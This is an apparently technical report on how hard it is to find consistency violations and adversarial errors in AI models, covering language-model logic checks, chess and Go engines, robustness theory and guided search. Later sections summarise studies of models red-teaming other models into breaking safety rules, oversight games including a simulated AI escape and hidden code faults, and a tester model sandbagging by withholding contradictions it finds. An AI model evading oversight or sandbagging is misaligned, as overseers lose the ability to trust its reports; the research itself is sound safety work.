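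The forward-implication check requires that if the model accepts "dog" as the next word, it also accepts "mammal". The transitivity check adds the premise that every dog is a mammal. The negation check requires the model to accept a word after exactly one of "is a" and "is not a", and the mutual-exclusivity check requires it to accept exactly one of "mammal" and "reptile". This is how often the smallest and largest models in each family satisfied a rule better than chance:

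| Family | Transitivity | Forward implication | Negation | Mutual exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270M to 12B | 81.0% → 40.4% | 79.7% → 45.2% | 18.5% → 19.2% | 48.7% → 54.7% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 52.7% → 35.2% | 68.7% → 50.0% | 23.1% → 22.7% | 64.0% → 60.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 76.4% → 56.4% | 82.8% → 64.1% | 17.2% → 20.9% | 58.2% → 65.9% |

The declines on the first two rules are large and appear in all three families. Richardson's group warns against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the way the score works supports that warning.

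An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion false. If P₁ is the model's probability for "dog" and P₂ its probability for "mammal", the score treats the two as independent and gives the implication a probability of

1 − P₁(1 − P₂).

Two coin flips would satisfy the constraint 75% of the time, so a model has to score above 0.75 to pass. Suppose a small model has P₁ = 0.3 and P₂ = 0.5. It scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and passes, mainly because it gives a low probability to the statement that a golden retriever is a dog. A larger model with P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.6 gives both true statements a higher probability, but it scores 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 and fails.

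I made up the numbers above, but the measured trend is in the same direction. The smallest Gemma model gave the broader word a higher probability than the specific one in 64.7% of examples, and the largest did so in only 30.1%.

A next-word probability depends partly on what people usually write, and people more often call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal. The larger model's ranking would be a mistake if these were probabilities that the statements are true, because a golden retriever can't be more likely to be a dog than to be a mammal. Richardson's group rescaled the probabilities to allow for the number of plausible next words, but in the forward-implication check both words follow the same text, so the rescaling moves them in the same direction and can't change which one ranks higher. A larger model that better predicts what people write could therefore fail this check more often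 without being inconsistent about what is true.

Larger Qwen3 models are more consistent in the paraphrase study but less consistent in this one, so model family alone can't explain why the results differ. The studies also differ in the rule they test, in whether the model states an answer, and in whether it has been trained as an assistant. Asking the assistant versions of these models directly whether a golden retriever is a dog, and whether it is a mammal, would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the paraphrase results are better evidence about contradictions that a user would see.

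The type of rule still matters when models do state their answers, as the earlier results on logical rewordings and on preferences showed.

### Frontier models

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, the most recent being GPT-5.5. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase describing that probability. In a separate query, they asked the model to turn its phrase back into a number. If a model turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error was 5.

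Smaller models did much worse than larger ones from the same developer. The average error was 4.6 for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano. For Google's Gemma 4, it was 7.6 for the 26-billion-parameter version and 20.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-5.4-nano did worse than a model that ignored the number and always answered 50, which would have an average error of 25.

Among the full-size models, newer releases brought little further improvement. GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 had errors of 4.6, 5.2, 7.2, 5.0 and 4.5 points. Some error is unavoidable because one phrase must cover a range of numbers. A model that returns only k different numbers has an average error of at least 25/k, and this minimum is about 1.7 points for GPT-5.5. Its remaining 2.8 points are too small to count as a serious contradiction, so this check may have little left to find in the strongest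 models.

Less familiar inputs still expose frequent contradictions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions and transformed versions of them. The transformations were swapping the colours, mirroring the board from left to right, and replacing standard chess notation with a description in words. Two evaluations counted as inconsistent if they differed by more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. When a model gave ordinary scores to both positions in a pair, the scores were inconsistent in 13.0% to 40.9% of cases. Random search would need between two and eight such pairs per violation, whereas Leela's mirroring check needed thousands of positions, though with a different threshold.

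On these tests, the models that agreed best with Stockfish were also the most stable. Ranking the six by average gap between paired evaluations, including pairs of positions one move apart, gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, except that the top two are swapped. The order among the better models depends on the measure. GPT-5.1 had the smallest average gap, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest share of inconsistent pairs.

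Rotating the board by 180 degrees made every model's evaluations inconsistent for most positions. Hu's group used positions without pawns, where rotation shouldn't change the evaluation, and kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally. The best model was consistent on 10.6% of the 500 pairs and the worst on 1.6%. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals, and in 1,324 of those refusals they wrongly called the position illegal. In 818 cases they cited extra kings that weren't on the board.

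The positions may explain some of this, since they came from playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. But the original positions were just as odd and caused far fewer refusals. The models seem to misread chess notation when the pieces are in unusual places. This fits the expectation that violations shift to stranger inputs as models improve, although six models from a single period can't show that shift happening.

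### Random variation between runs

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a consistency check may pick up this random variation rather than a conflict between its answers to different questions. Fluri et al. argue that nobody should trust a model with high-stakes decisions if randomness alone often makes it contradict itself. The distinction still matters when measuring how much effort it takes to find violations, because averaging over repeated queries can remove random variation.

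Suppose a forecaster's average answers to a question and its negation add up to exactly 1, but each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07. If the variation is normally distributed, a tester who asks each question once and counts any sum more than 0.1 away from 1 as a violation would record a violation rate of about 16%, even though the forecaster's average answers are consistent. Asking each question five times and averaging the answers lowers the rate to about 0.2%.

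Many studies try to remove the variation by having the model always choose its most probable next word, as Faghih's and Lunardi's groups did. This doesn't always work with commercial models; GPT-4's answers still varied. Hu's group also used the most predictable setting but evaluated each position only once, and acknowledges that it can't estimate how much the answers would have varied between runs.

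Even when this method works, it can hide how uncertain a model is. A model that favours one answer over another by 51% to 49% gives the same answer every time to the same wording, then switches after a trivial paraphrase. The contradiction is real, but it comes from a near tie rather than two firm, conflicting beliefs.

Repeating identical inputs measures the variation directly. Petridis and colleagues ran their whole round trip five times for each number. GPT-5.4 nearly always produced the same phrase for a given number, whereas the smaller Gemma 4 model produced about three different phrases in five attempts. To test whether the returned numbers were related to the starting numbers, the researchers also shuffled the pairings 5,000 times and counted how often a shuffled set had an error as low as the real one. This happened about 10% of the time for Mistral-7B, so its results could plausibly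 be due to chance, but almost never for most of the other models.

The same approach would work for paraphrases. If a model changes its answer on 12% of exact repeats and on 20% of paraphrases, only the extra 8 points are evidence that the wording matters.

This repetition increases the number of queries a search needs. The number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a model that varies half as much needs a quarter as many. In the round-trip experiment, the strongest models varied less than most of the small ones. If a new model halves both the violation rate and the random variation, a tester needs twice as many tests but a quarter as many queries for each, so the number of queries per genuine violation falls by half. Once a single query per question is precise enough, less variation no longer reduces the number of queries, and halving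 the violation rate doubles the queries needed per genuine violation.

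## How can violations be rare on average and still lie close to ordinary inputs?

A violation rate describes how a model does on typical inputs (the average case), not on the inputs least favourable to it (the worst case). For example, image classifiers label most photographs correctly, yet a guided search can find a barely visible change to almost any of those photographs that produces a wrong label.

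### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a neural network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The right answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so we can check consistency by testing whether two points at the same distance get the same label.

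After training on 50 million points, the network labelled 20 million random test points without error. The researchers then started from random points and moved each one along its sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error, stopping at the first wrong label. Points on the inner sphere moved an average of only 0.18 before the network mislabelled them. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

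They also proved that any model with a small share of errors must have errors nearby. If a model mislabels a share m of the inner sphere in d dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − m) / √d.

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − m) is the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability m.

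The proof starts with errors that form a cap, the piece of a sphere's surface that a flat cut slices off, because any other arrangement of the same size puts errors closer to other points on average. The squares of a random point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d. A cap that holds a share m of the surface therefore begins about Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√d above the equator. Most points lie very near the equator for the same reason, so a typical point has to move roughly that far to reach an error.

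In 10,000 dimensions, √d is 100, and the distances are:

- at an error share of one in a thousand: 3.09/100 ≈ 0.03
- at an error share of one in a million: 4.75/100 ≈ 0.05

Random search now takes a thousand times as many tests to find an error, but the distance to the nearest error has grown only from 3% to 5% of the radius. Doubling the original distance would require reducing the error share to about one in three billion.

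These distances are upper limits, so a model could have errors much closer than this. Gilmer's group trained 60 networks of three different designs, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit.

### Counting pairs

Contradictions can also be rare per pair but numerous in total, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. Suppose a model judges 10,000 statements, which form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, pairs. If one pair in a million breaks a check, the set contains about 50 contradictions. If a better model cuts the rate tenfold, the same set contains about 5, but a set of 32,000 statements would again contain about 50.

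This assumes that one in a million is the average rate over all the pairs in the set. Most pairs of statements are unrelated and can't contradict each other, so a tester can't multiply a rate measured on questions and their negations by 50 million.

The expected number of violations is 50 whether or not they are independent, but independence affects how they are spread. If they were independent, the chance of finding none in the set would be e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. Because the pairs share statements, however, a single wrong answer could cause all 50 contradictions, and another set of 10,000 statements might contain none.

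Finding these contradictions takes fewer queries than the violation rate suggests. The tester can ask about each statement once, store the answers and compare them afterwards. This takes 10,000 queries for 50 contradictions, or 200 each, but it still takes a million comparisons per contradiction. A program can make these comparisons easily if it has a list of which statements are related, but it is not practical for a person to read every pair.

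### Nearly perfect and perfect

The sphere theorem sets no useful limit for a model that makes no errors, and Gilmer's group trained one. This simpler network rotates a point, squares each coordinate, and adds up the squares using learned weights. It labels every point correctly exactly when all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the weights were in that range, so no search could have found an error.

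When the researchers trained the same network on only a million points, most of the weights were out of range, yet 20 million random tests again found no errors. The paper gives 325 out-of-range weights and an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ in one place, and 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in another. Even at the higher rate, random search would need an average of 100 billion tests to find one error. Someone who can read the weights can find an error without testing, because if a weight is greater than 1, the point at distance 1 along that weight's axis gets the wrong label.

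A perfect chess or Go player would be like the network with no bad weights. It would evaluate every position correctly, so it couldn't violate a consistency check. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, note that a Go program with unlimited search would always find the best move. As a program approaches that limit, its violations disappear, and the number of positions a random search must check to find one grows without bound.

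Guided search could follow a different curve. Reading 500 weights takes the same effort whether one or 300 of them are bad, so the effort needed to find an error could stay low until the last error disappears and only then become infinite. We therefore can't infer from the existence of a perfect player how quickly that effort rises for models that are very good but imperfect.

More training doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to perfection either. Gilmer's group started one network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average loss (the quantity that training reduces) fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and errors reappeared within 1,000 steps.

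### Can a larger model be smoother?

There is a theoretical reason to hope that size helps. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) compares the number of parameters a model needs to fit its training data with the number it needs to fit the data smoothly. It measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their outputs differ by at most L × r, so a small L limits how badly a model can violate a check on nearby inputs.

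Fitting n data points takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the dimension of the data. In between, a model with k parameters must have

L ≳ √(nd/k),

leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise level. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, plain fitting takes about a million parameters and smooth fitting about 10 billion. A model with 100 million parameters would have an L of at least about 10, and quadrupling its size would halve that minimum.

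The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of the data that makes any smooth function nearly constant over most of it. The probability that such a function matches random labels on n points is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of models is therefore likely to include a function that matches the labels only if it contains a huge number of different functions. The logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, k, so k has to be at least about nd/L².

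Bubeck and Sellke applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension of photographs, which is far lower than the number of pixels. They cite one published figure of about 40. With 14 million images, that would require only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had, but they give a reason why the relevant dimension could be higher.

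The result depends more on some of its assumptions than on others. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several, including the assumption that data points are independent, but isoperimetry is harder to drop. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), a version for general bounded data gives a minimum L on the order of n^(1/d). For a million points in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 1.001, which is practically no constraint. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves a version for two-layer networks whatever their weights, but three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law.

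Even where the law holds, it only shows that small models can't be smooth. A large model can be, but training may not find the smooth solution. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks for which a robust classifier exists but learning one is computationally intractable under a broad model of learning algorithms. Their follow-up with a fourth researcher, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), extends this to classifiers that tolerate changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

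A developer could also stop enlarging a model too early. At half the size it needed to make no errors in 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer's simpler network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Those rates are too low for any ordinary test set to have shown that the network was too small.

### Images, board positions and text

Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer's group constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the geometry of the data doesn't require errors to be this close, and networks could become more robust without becoming more accurate.

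Errors under random noise are a better guide to how close the nearest error lies. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues added noise to images and measured how much it took for a classifier to get 1% of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate produced a 1% error rate, the nearest error would be 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 from the original image. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies are about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far. For most of the images Ford's group tested, the distance to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary predicts.

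Dimension also seems to matter on real images, but for a different reason than in the theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. Errors became easier to reach as resolution rose, even though each class of pictures filled too little of the space for a leading theorem to guarantee anything. For one network, going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels cut the squared change per pixel needed to reach an error by a factor of four, which halves the distance relative to the size of the image. On a sphere with a fixed error share, the same increase in dimension would cut the distance about sixfold. The researchers don't determine whether the data or the design of the networks causes the effect.

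In Go and in text, distance means the number of stones or words that differ. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) includes a theorem about sequences of n independently drawn symbols. If errors make up a share m of all sequences, most sequences are within about √(n · ln(1/m)) changes of an error, up to a constant factor. With an error share of one in a million, that is about 71 of the 361 points on a Go board, or 17 words in a 20-word question. Changing 17 of 20 words produces a different question, so we learn almost nothing about paraphrases from the theorem. Its assumption of independence also doesn't hold for real words or stones.

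In practice, errors in Go are much closer than that. Lan and colleagues took positions from 99 games and added one or two stones that made no difference to the outcome, which gave them about 600,000 altered positions per game. They tested KataGo, the strongest of their four programs, using its network without search. In 92% of games, they found an altered position where it chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. This took an average of about 128,000 evaluations per game, so failures were rare among the altered positions even though nearly every game had one within two stones. Lan and colleagues couldn't steer a game into these positions, though others have designed strategies that beat Go programs.

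Counting explains this better than geometry does, and the same counting argument applies to text. If each word in a 20-word sentence has one acceptable substitute, the sentence has 2²⁰, or about a million, versions. A model that fails on one version in a million would average about one failure per sentence, though its failures might all fall in a few difficult sentences. Today's language models fail far more often than that, as the paraphrase results for Qwen3 showed.

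### A nearby error can still be hard to find

In Ford's example, the nearest error is 0.23 away, but a tester who takes random steps of that length will essentially never hit it. A random step spreads its length over 3,072 dimensions, so it typically moves only 0.23/√3,072 ≈ 0.004 toward the error, about 1/55 of the distance needed. A tester who can compute the right direction from the network's internals may need only a few steps.

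Etesami and colleagues proved that a method that chooses each query based on earlier answers can find a nearby error in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence and with 1/m, whereas methods that fix all their queries in advance can need exponentially many. But the adaptive method's guarantee still depends on 1/m, so it also weakens as errors become rarer.

More search by the model can also make nearby errors harder to find. Lan's group tested KataGo on 19 games that an earlier program had played against itself. They found a losing move in every game when KataGo used only its network, but in only 68% of games when it searched 50 nodes per position. With that search, they had to evaluate an average of about 90,000 altered positions, up from about 18,000, and each evaluation took about 50 times as much computing. However, a search of only 5 nodes made errors easier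 to find than no search.

In some cases, no efficient search can find the nearby errors. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a classification task in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Inputs that would fool it exist close by, but producing one means forging a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A searcher with unlimited computing could try every possible signature. They also built a version in which the classifier must label every input. It is still an open question whether a practical task such as image classification can get the same protection.

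## How far can a better search lower the cost, and must the searcher keep pace with the model?

If each random test has probability p of finding a violation, random search takes 1/p tests per violation on average, however clever the tester is. A guided search can do better because the tester can use near misses to decide where to look next. Researchers have measured improvements from less than twofold to more than a hundredfold, with the smallest on a target that was allowed to search before answering.

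### Breeding bad chess positions

Fluri and colleagues tried guided search on the board-transformation check, with Leela at 1,600 nodes. Their genetic algorithm needs only the engine's answers and no access to its workings. It runs as follows:

1. Generate a population of 1,000 random positions without pawns.
2. Score each position by the difference between Leela's evaluations of the board and of the same board turned by 180 degrees. A higher score means a worse contradiction.
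3. Select parents by tournament. Positions compete in groups of a tenth of the population, and the highest scores win.
4. Pair the winners at random and swap pieces between the two boards (crossover). If both sides have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the boards might trade knights for bishops.
5. Change each board slightly by a randomly chosen rule (mutation), such as moving a piece to an empty square, changing whose turn it is or rotating the board.
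6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 20 generations, then start again with a new population, until the total reaches 50,000 positions.

Random sampling found a difference above 0.05 in 15.0% of its positions, compared with 8.9% for the genetic algorithm. But the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many large differences. Three runs of the genetic algorithm gave similar results, and one produced a difference above 1, larger than any that random sampling found.

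The shortfall in small differences may come from how the comparison was made. If the random baseline covered all seven symmetries, each position had seven chances to exceed 0.05, while the genetic algorithm gave it only one. Guidance would then improve the search by more than ninefold. But some of the violations the genetic algorithm found may nearly duplicate one another. One of its mutations turns the board by 180 degrees, which produces the same pair of positions in reverse order. Unless the researchers removed these repeats, the count overstates the number of separate failures.

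A ninefold gain over a long search also may not help a tester find the first violation sooner, because the first 1,000 positions are random. At the baseline rate of 0.4% for differences above 0.25, about four of them would already be violations, so a tester who needs only one gains nothing from guidance. But for a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 random positions, a ninefold higher rate would cut the average search to something like 1,100 tests.

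In a forum post the same year, the researchers reported a much larger gain, up to 40 times, with strong failures rising from 0.01% of positions to 0.4%. The post probably reports an earlier round of measurements. Other rates for Leela also changed between versions of the paper, such as the recommended-move rate above 0.25 at 400 nodes, which went from 0.1% to 0.2%. The ratio is also imprecise, because 0.01% of 50,000 positions is five positions, and with rounding the true count could be from three to seven. The ninefold figure is therefore safer to use.

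### Reading the model's internals

A tester who can see inside the model may not need to search this way. Fluri's group demonstrated this on its classifier, which labels each case "violation" or "no violation" of human rights. The classifier's attention layer gives every fact a weight, which sets how much that fact counts.

The group sampled 500 cases and had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact in each, then checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. When they picked the fact at random, the classifier changed its decision only in cases where its prediction had been close to 50%. When they picked the fact with the most weight, half of the "no violation" decisions flipped. Only 7% flipped in the other direction, which the researchers attributed to a strong bias towards finding violations.

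The classifier returns the weights with its first answer, so choosing the fact takes no extra queries. Each test takes one query for the original case and one for the reworded version. Half the tests on "no violation" cases succeed, so finding a contradiction takes about four queries and two paraphrases, which a person has to check.

In a case with 20 facts, seeing the weights reduces the number of tests needed by at most a factor of 20. A tester who chooses a fact at random has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the heaviest, so random rewording must succeed at least a twentieth as often as rewording that fact. A tester who can't see the weights could also reword every fact in turn.

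A tester who understands what the internals mean can save far more work. In the sphere network of the previous section, reading 500 weights replaced an expected 100 billion random tests. But that network had a known safe range for every weight, and large language models have no comparable ranges. The legal classifier falls in between, since an attention weight is only a hint about which fact matters. Developers can use such hints more readily than outside testers, who often see only a model's answers.

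### Checking fewer Go positions

In Go, Lan and colleagues saved effort on checking candidates instead of on choosing them. Unlike turning a pawnless chess board, adding a stone to a Go board might change who is winning, so the researchers had to establish that the stone made no difference before counting a changed answer as an error. To check this, they used an examiner, a copy of KataGo that searched 800 nodes per position. They treated two positions as equivalent if the examiner's estimates of the chance of winning were within 10 percentage points.

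In the test of the target program's own estimates, the target made an error if its estimate for the altered position differed from the examiner's by at least 50 points. Running the examiner on every candidate would have taken a great deal of compute, so the researchers used the target to rule some out. If the examiner's estimates for the original and altered positions are within 10 points of each other, an error puts the target's estimate for the altered position at least 50 − 10 = 40 points from the examiner's estimate for the original. The examiner had already evaluated the original, so the researchers could run only the target, which needs little compute, on each altered position and discard the position if this difference was below 40.

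This filter removed more than 99% of candidates when the target used its neural network without search. Compared with checking every candidate, the whole procedure was 80 times as fast for KataGo's network and 163 times as fast for the network of Leela Zero, a weaker program. In NoGo, a related board game, it was 307 times as fast.

The researchers gave no speed-ups for targets that search, but we can calculate them from the number of evaluations. Suppose the target evaluates T positions at N nodes each and the examiner evaluates E positions at 800 nodes each. By their formula, adjusted to count the target's own search, the speed-up is

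800T / (NT + 800E).

These are the results for KataGo on 19 games, with the speed-up in the last column worked out this way:

| Target's nodes | Games with an error found | Target evaluations per game | Examiner evaluations per game | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,016 | 41 | 24 |
| 5 | 95% | 4,454 | 2,322 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 95% | 6,501 | 3,147 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 89% | 18,516 | 13,903 | 1.3 |
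| 50 | 58% | 76,426 | 42,974 | 1.6 |

The tester consulted the examiner about once for every 25 positions at one node, and more than once for every two positions at 50 nodes. A filter can't save much computing at the higher rate. Computing per game rose from about 34,000 nodes to 38 million, and the search still failed in 42% of games.

However, nearly all of the speed-up in the table disappears between one node and five, with no clear trend after that. The shortcut may work poorly with any search at all, rather than getting steadily worse as the target becomes stronger. Nineteen games is also a small sample.

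### Does the gain grow or shrink as the target improves?

Lan's comparison of four Go programs doesn't settle this either. KataGo, the strongest, wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both search 800 nodes. In the search for badly chosen moves, the speed-up was slightly larger for KataGo's network (155-fold) than for the other three (122-fold to 133-fold). In the search for bad estimates of the chance of winning, KataGo's speed-up was 80-fold, compared with 163-fold for Leela Zero and 14-fold for CGI, which made errors so readily that it left the filter little room to speed up the search. The difference between KataGo's two figures is about as large as the differences between programs.

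The ninefold gain in chess was measured on Leela at 1,600 nodes, so it can't show a trend. The contradiction rates for language models in this report come from preset questions, with no guided search for comparison. No published study seems to have run the same random search and the same guided search for consistency violations on a series of increasingly strong models.

If guidance reduces the compute per violation by a constant factor, it only delays the rise in compute as the engine searches more. The compute needed to find each violation in Leela grows as N^(1+α), where N is the number of nodes searched and α is the exponent measured earlier, roughly 0.9 for recommended moves and 0.3 for board transformations. A ninefold reduction is therefore cancelled once the engine searches 9^(1/(1+α)) times as many nodes, which is 3.2 times as many for recommended moves and 5.4 times as many for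 board transformations.

The genetic algorithm's advantage over random sampling may grow for a while as models improve. The algorithm starts from small contradictions and works toward large ones, and on the recommended-move check, small discrepancies fade more slowly than large ones as Leela searches more. A guided search could therefore still find severe failures after they had become too rare for random sampling. This only works if small discrepancies lie near large ones, and the advantage must eventually disappear because a perfect player would have no discrepancies to select for.

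### When the tester's own ability matters

Finding contradictions in Leela takes almost no chess skill. A program can run the genetic algorithm if it can shuffle pieces, turn the board and subtract one evaluation from another, even if it would lose every game to Leela. Once somebody has written a check that a simple program can verify, the searcher doesn't have to keep pace with the model.

Lan's method, by contrast, depends on an examiner that evaluates positions well. The researchers normally used an examiner stronger than the target, but the same added stones could still cause it to make errors, so they made it consider the best move from the original position. With this hint, the method can find errors even when the examiner and the target are the same program, which slightly reduces the need for a stronger examiner.

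People also had more trouble confirming the mistakes of stronger targets. Lan's group showed 100 of the examples to three amateur Go players. Once they had seen the better move, the players could confirm every mistake the target made using only its network, but only 70% of those it made after searching. A program that looks ahead avoids the crudest blunders, so its remaining mistakes are subtler, and some take a stronger player to confirm.

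Language models provide more data on how the two abilities interact, though from a different kind of test. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 600 pairs of models in which a tester model tried to get a target model to break its safety rules. The study measured general ability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

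A stronger tester succeeded more often, and a stronger target gave way less often. For most targets, what mattered was the gap between the two. If the tester scores a on the exam and the target scores t, the researchers define the gap as

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)),

which is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is ahead. They then fit the success rate s with an S-shaped curve,

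ln(s/(1 − s)) = kδ + b,

with median values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When tester and target score the same, the curve gives a success rate of 31%. A tester at 90% facing a target at 80% succeeds 65% of the time, and with the scores reversed, 10%. If the weaker tester improves from 80% to 90%, the rate returns to 31%.

If a tester doesn't improve, its success rate falls quickly once the target is well ahead. Each time the target's error rate on the exam halves, the success rate is then divided by about 2^1.73 ≈ 3.3, and the effort per success rises accordingly. Panfilov and colleagues forecast from this that human testers will become less and less effective, but they tested no humans. They represented a person by an exam score of 89.8% and assumed that the curve for model testers would also apply to people.

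The gap predicts success fairly well. A curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also gave close predictions for commercial reasoning models left out of the fit. However, four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of unusually strict safety training. Better methods also let testers succeed across a wider gap. The exam is only a rough measure of skill at this task, since a tester's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social science than in science and engineering. A weak model with specialised training could therefore do better than expected from its exam score.

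Contradictions probably don't follow the same curve. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a more capable target is better at working out what a tester wants. In a consistency check, the questions are ordinary and the tester can ask each one in a separate query, so the target has nothing to refuse and may have no sign that anyone will compare its answers. Its ability still matters because a better model makes fewer errors, but it isn't using that ability to resist the tester. The capability gap should therefore matter most when the tester has to invent a new check or judge whether two complicated inputs are equivalent.

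### Keeping pace may not be enough

Even a tester that improves as fast as its target can lose ground. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it. They give each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and with ratings E_G for the overseer and E_H for its opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

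1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point disadvantage gives 24% and a 400-point disadvantage gives 9%.

A model's rating in a role depends on its general ability, which the researchers measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They model the role rating as flat for models too weak to play, then rising linearly with general ability, then flat again once more ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising part can differ between roles. Suppose 100 points of general ability add 50 points to an overseer's rating and 100 points to its opponent's. If their ratings start equal and the overseer keeps pace in general ability, with both gaining 400 points, its rating ends up 200 points behind and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%.

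Engels and colleagues found such differences in four games. In a debate game, where a judge hears two models argue opposite sides, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. A simulated escape from an AI company showed the same pattern, and in Mafia, a game about finding a hidden traitor, overseers also gained more from general ability than their opponents did. But in the fourth game, where one model hides a fault in a computer program and another inspects the code, general ability helped the hider much more. This was because stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked at all, though their working faults were no more likely to escape notice.

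The researchers also calculated how often oversight succeeds when it proceeds in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a total gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. Wider gaps give lower rates. The games are all simplified, and Chatbot Arena partly measures people's preferences rather than a model's ability.

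For consistency violations, the corresponding slopes would be how fast a tester gets better at finding contradictions and how fast a target gets better at avoiding them. If the first slope is at least as steep as the second, automated testers that improve along with the models could hold queries per violation steady, or even reduce them. If the first slope is shallower, queries per violation will rise even when every new target faces an equally new tester. Nobody seems to have measured either slope. Measuring them would take an experiment like Panfilov's, with testers and targets of many strengths, that counted queries per contradiction.

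Even if the number of queries per violation stays the same, finding each violation would take more computing if newer testers and targets use more computing per answer. Human time could stay flat only if people don't have to do more vetting, and the example of the amateur Go players suggests that people sometimes will have to.

Using one model to test another also raises the question of whether to trust the tester. Panfilov's group mentions sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Consistency checks guard against false reports, because a person or a simple program can confirm a reported contradiction without trusting the tester, but they don't protect against a tester that finds contradictions and doesn't report them.

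## What did it cost to defeat superhuman Go programs, before and after retraining?

Lan and colleagues could put extra stones anywhere on the board, but an opponent in a real game has to lure the program into a bad position using only legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their exploit, a repeatable way of making the program fail, won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 nodes (called "visits") per move. With that much search, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

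### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang's group trained a second network, the adversary, in much the same way, except that its opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo. They kept training data only from the adversary's own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

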